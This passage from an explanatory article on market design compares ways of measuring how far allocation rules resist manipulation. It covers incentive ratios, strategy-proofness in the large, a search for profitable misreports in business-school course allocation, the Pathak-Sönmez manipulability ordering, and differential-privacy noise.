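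*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) shows that the ratio can also be unbounded when traders bring goods to exchange instead of fixed budgets. A trader's income then depends on the prices of the goods she owns, so misreporting her preferences can change her budget as well as the prices she pays.

As with the probabilistic serial rule, random markets are much less vulnerable than the worst ones. Chen and colleagues simulated markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 items, and tried 1,000 random misreports by one buyer in each. In some settings they found no profitable lie, and the largest gain from lying was a factor of at most 1.15. This is weaker evidence than the probabilistic serial simulation, which tried every relevant order, because a systematic search might find better lies.

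### Rules on which the two tests disagree

A city may want to divide a budget among projects according to which ones residents approve of. A resident's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects they like. A strategy-proof rule that wastes nothing must sometimes leave a resident with no money for any project they like. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) therefore asked which fair and efficient rules come closest to strategy-proofness. They found that the *Nash product rule*, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities, has an incentive ratio of 2, and that no other rule with the same guarantee of fairness to groups has a lower ratio.

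For the *maximum payment rule*, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of voters. This rule gives each voter an equal share of the budget to direct. The project with the most approvals receives the shares of everyone who approves of it, those voters drop out, and the process repeats until no voters remain. Suppose 100 people vote on projects *a*, *b* and *c*, and ties go to *a*.

| Voters | Projects they approve |
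|---|---|
| 47 | *a* |
| 3 | *a*, *b* |
| 48 | *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *c* |

Project *b* has 51 approvals and the others have 50 each, so *b* gets 51% of the budget, *a* gets 47%, and *c* gets 2%. If one of the two voters who like only *c* votes for *a* instead, *a* ties with *b* and wins the tie. Project *a* then takes 51%, the 48 people who like both *b* and *c* remain, and *c* gets the other 49%. The voter has multiplied her utility by 24.5, and the factor would be about ten times as large with 1,000 voters.

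The maximum payment rule is still SP-L for any fixed list of projects, like every anonymous voting rule. The lie works only when two projects are exactly one vote apart, which becomes rare when many people vote at random. SP-L therefore does not bound the largest gain one voter could make, and a large ratio does not show that voters in a large city have much reason to lie.

The opposite disagreement also occurs. Under the *round-robin* rule, people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, report that it has an incentive ratio of 2, the same limit as for the probabilistic serial rule. But round-robin is close to the Harvard course draft, which is manipulable in the large, whereas manipulations of the probabilistic serial rule vanish as the number of copies of each item grows. The incentive ratio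 thus fails to distinguish the two rules.

Huang and colleagues did find a difference when several people lie together. For groups of up to *c* people, they examine the most any one member can gain if no member loses, and how much every member can gain at once.

| Limit on the gain | Nash welfare rule | Probabilistic serial | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest member, if no member loses | *c* + 1 | *c* + 1 | None for two or more people |
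| Every member at once | 2 | *c* + 1 | *c* + 1 |

Under the Nash welfare rule, which is equivalent to a Fisher market with equal budgets, even a large group misreporting together cannot more than double every member's utility. Under either of the other rules, a group of five could in the worst case multiply every member's utility by up to six. The large-market results for a single person misreporting do not cover such groups.

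### Searching for lies in real schools

Budish and colleagues measured incentives under A-CEEI, the course-allocation rule with nearly equal budgets, by checking whether real students could have gained from misreporting their preferences. They used data from Cognomos, which runs course allocation for universities. They first needed a faster way to find prices, because testing each misreport meant reallocating every student's courses.

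Earlier software took about a day on a group of powerful servers. The new program solves even the largest cases in under an hour on an ordinary laptop, and in every real case so far it has found prices at which no course is overfull and every course with a price above zero is full. It does this partly by making small changes to students' budgets. Because these changes depend on what students report, a student might gain by lying. The researchers therefore kept the rule SP-L by adding the EF-TB constraint, which requires that no student envy another with a worse lottery number.

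Their artificial manipulator starts from a student's honest weights on the courses. It multiplies or divides each weight in turn by a set factor, keeps the single change that helps most, and repeats until no change helps. It runs this search with factors of 16,000, 800, 40 and 2. It tests each change on only five simulated allocations, so many apparent gains are due to luck. The researchers therefore retested each candidate on up to 100 more allocations and then on another 100, and kept only those whose gains remained statistically significant.

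The manipulator has one of two levels of information. In the *randomness* version, the manipulator knows every other student's report but not the lottery. In the *population* version, the manipulator knows only which reports are typical, because each simulation draws the other students at random, with replacement, from the real ones. This is close to the interim calculation in the definition of SP-L, except that a report nobody submitted can never be drawn.

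The experiment covered three business schools: a small one with about 150 students, an Ivy League school with about 500 and another of about the same size. Each offered about 50 classes. The table gives the number of students who could gain and, in brackets, the average rise in their utility.

| School and version | No envy constraint | EF-TB | Contested EF-TB | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
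| Small, randomness | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Small, population | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Ivy League, randomness | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Ivy League, population | 20 (7.4%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 | 117 (20.7%) |
| Other, randomness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| Other, population | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 | 64 (21.6%) |

The Harvard draft, which fails the large-market test, served as a check that the search could find lies where they exist. The search found many at every school.

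The EF-TB column is surprising because this version of A-CEEI is SP-L, yet 15 students at the Ivy League school could gain by misreporting, and 11 still could without knowing the other students' reports. A market of 500 students was not large enough to eliminate the gains. The researchers had worked on the project for more than a year without predicting the manipulation from their program's design. They are not sure why only this school was vulnerable, but two of its courses were so popular that their prices exceeded some students' entire budgets.

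### How Alice gets the last seat

Budish and colleagues illustrate the manipulation with a simplified example. Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a popular computer science course. Alice wants even more to do independent research with her adviser, which is free because places are unlimited. Bob's second choice is an economics course that is cheap but already full.

If both report honestly, Bob can afford economics and will overfill it unless he spends his budget on computer science. The program therefore adjusts the budgets slightly so that Bob can afford computer science and Alice cannot. Even if Alice has the better lottery number, the EF-TB constraint protects her only if she envies Bob. She does not, because she prefers her research to his computer science course, so she ends up with research alone.

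Alice can get around this by claiming to like research less than computer science. Whenever she has the better number, she now appears to envy Bob if he takes the seat, so the constraint, which the designers added to discourage lying, stops the program from lowering her budget below his. This raises her chance of getting the seat. She loses nothing by lying, because research is free and she gets it anyway. She doesn't need detailed information about other students, only to know that research always has room.

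Their repair is *contested* EF-TB. When the program checks whether a student envies someone with a worse number, it adds all the free courses to the other person's timetable. An honest Alice would prefer computer science plus research to research alone, so the constraint now protects her without her having to lie. In the experiments, only two students could still gain by misreporting under this stronger version, one by 0.04% at one school and the other by 0.02% at another.

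Market size does not remove every opportunity to gain by misreporting. Suppose Alice has already taken economics and wants only the computer science seat, while Bob wants both courses and prefers economics. If Bob's budget is large enough, he takes both. Alice could claim economics as her second choice. She would then overfill economics if she failed to get computer science, so the program tends to keep Bob's budget too low for both courses, and Alice gets the computer science seat. But if economics has room, she may get a course she does not want.

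### How far to trust the search

The researchers treated the students' reports as their true preferences. If students had already misreported, or had described their tastes badly, the experiment measured gains against the wrong preferences. The search also changes one course weight at a time, so it could miss better misreports that change several at once. On the other hand, it could simulate the whole allocation, which no student can do, so students may be unable to find some of the misreports it found.

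Three schools are also a small sample, and the Ivy League school shows how much they can differ. The experiment did not cover the original form of A-CEEI, with purely random budgets, because that software is too slow. Budish and colleagues suspect that a lie like Alice's second one could work there too, since claiming to want a course would raise its price a little and leave Bob less money for the other. They also cite a 2015 study by Mason Wright and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik that adapted both rules to forming teams. When 17 students ranked each other, the version based on A-CEEI was significantly easier to manipulate than the one based on the Harvard draft.

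Two of the five authors, Budish and Othman, are founding directors of Cognomos, which sells the method as part of a product called Schedule Scout. They disclose this and published a flaw in the first version of their own program, which counts in their favour. But outsiders cannot easily repeat the work without the company's data, and the conclusion that the repaired version is hard to manipulate helps the company sell it.

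### Counting the cases in which lying helps

In 2013, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed a different comparison for cities choosing between imperfect rules. The comparison is made case by case, where a case is a complete list of preferences, priorities and school places. One rule is *at least as manipulable* as another if, in every case where some student can gain by lying under the second, some student can also gain by lying under the first. It is *more* manipulable if there is also a case where lying helps only under the first.

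Limiting how many schools students can list can give them a reason to lie. Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each, and three students all rank them in that order. Students choose in order of their test scores but may list only two schools. The student with the lowest score honestly lists A and B and gets nothing, but would have got C by listing it. If students could list three schools, nobody could gain by lying. A longer limit never creates a new reason to lie, so it makes the rule less manipulable.

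In 2009, Chicago dropped a rule much like Boston's for its selective high schools after families had already submitted their rankings. Its replacement took students in order of their scores but let them list only four schools. Pathak and Sönmez showed that the new rule was less manipulable than the old one. The large-market test cannot distinguish the two rules because both fail it. Under either rule, a student who knows roughly which schools are out of reach should not waste places on them.

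The ordering does not rank two rules if each is manipulable in cases where the other is not. It also counts a lie that gains almost nothing the same as one that changes a child's school. In simulated votes on budgets, Aziz and colleagues found that voters could manipulate the Nash product rule in nearly every case but never gained much. They could manipulate the maximum payment rule less often, but their gains could be much larger. A designer who looked only at how often lying helps would wrongly choose the maximum payment rule.

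### Adding noise

A designer can also limit one report's influence directly, by adding randomness to the result. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed this in 2007, using *differential privacy*, a condition that computer scientists had developed to protect people in statistical databases. A rule satisfies it if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is close to 1 + ε when the designer chooses a small ε.

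Suppose a seller offers film downloads to people who each value one at up to $1. She collects bids and must set a single price from 1 to 100 cents. She draws the price at random instead of making the usual choice of the price that would earn most. Each price gets a weight of e^(ε × *R*), where *R* is the revenue in dollars that the price would bring in, given the bids. One bid changes *R* by at most $1, so it changes the probability of each price by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.05, no bidder can raise their expected gain by more than about 5% by lying, whatever the others bid and however few they are.

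The drawback is a worse price. With 100 possible prices and ε = 0.05, the seller can be 95% sure of earning within $152 of the best possible revenue. If values are spread evenly from $0 to $1, the best price earns about 25 cents per person.

| Bidders | Best possible revenue | Largest likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $25 | everything |
| 10,000 | $2,500 | 6% |
| 100,000 | $25,000 | 0.6% |

Market size still affects the seller's revenue, but not whether bidders report honestly. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar trade-off by using a randomly placed grid, which hides any single report when the office calculates prices.

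Noise can also remove the reason to be honest. If the whole result barely depends on a person's report, they lose as little by lying as they gain. The film buyer avoids this problem because her own bid still decides whether she gets the film at the price drawn. Under rules that assign rooms or courses, what a person gets also has to depend on what they ask for. Michael Kearns, Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman later worked with a version for such cases, which requires only that one person's report hardly affect what *other* people receive.

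### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the manipulator knows | Which rules it covers | What it shows about one real market | Computation | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-L | A distribution of the others' reports, which may be wrong | Any envy-free rule, through a single theorem | Little, unless people far outnumber the possible reports | None, since a proof is enough | They hardly count once they become unlikely |
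| Incentive ratio | Every report | One proof for each rule and kind of preference | A limit at any size, often far above typical gains | None to apply it, though the best lie may be infeasible to find | The worst one sets the ratio |
| Search on real data | Whatever the researcher allows | Any rule that a computer can run quickly | Gains from the lies tried, in that market and year | Thousands of allocations | The search misses them unless they arise in the data |
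| Pathak-Sönmez ordering | Every report | Only pairs of rules that it can rank | Whether someone could gain, but not how much | None, since a proof is enough | Each counts as much as a common one |
| Noise | Every report | Rules designed around it | A limit on the gain, chosen in advance | Probabilities for every possible result | The limit covers them, at the cost of worse results |

The school experiments are also a modest test of SP-L. Under the Harvard draft, between 63 and 117 students in each trial could gain by misreporting. Under the two constrained versions of A-CEEI, which are SP-L, between 0 and 15 could. So the criterion distinguished the draft from the better rules even with 150 students. It could not be used to tell which of the two SP-L versions was safer, because that difference came from how the program treated free courses.

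Someone has to repeat the search whenever the program or the students change. The experiment measured what each student could gain when almost everyone else was honest, but students who learned Alice's trick might all use it at once. A school could run the search on each year's reports before publishing the timetables, but it would still need a way to find out whether those reports were honest.
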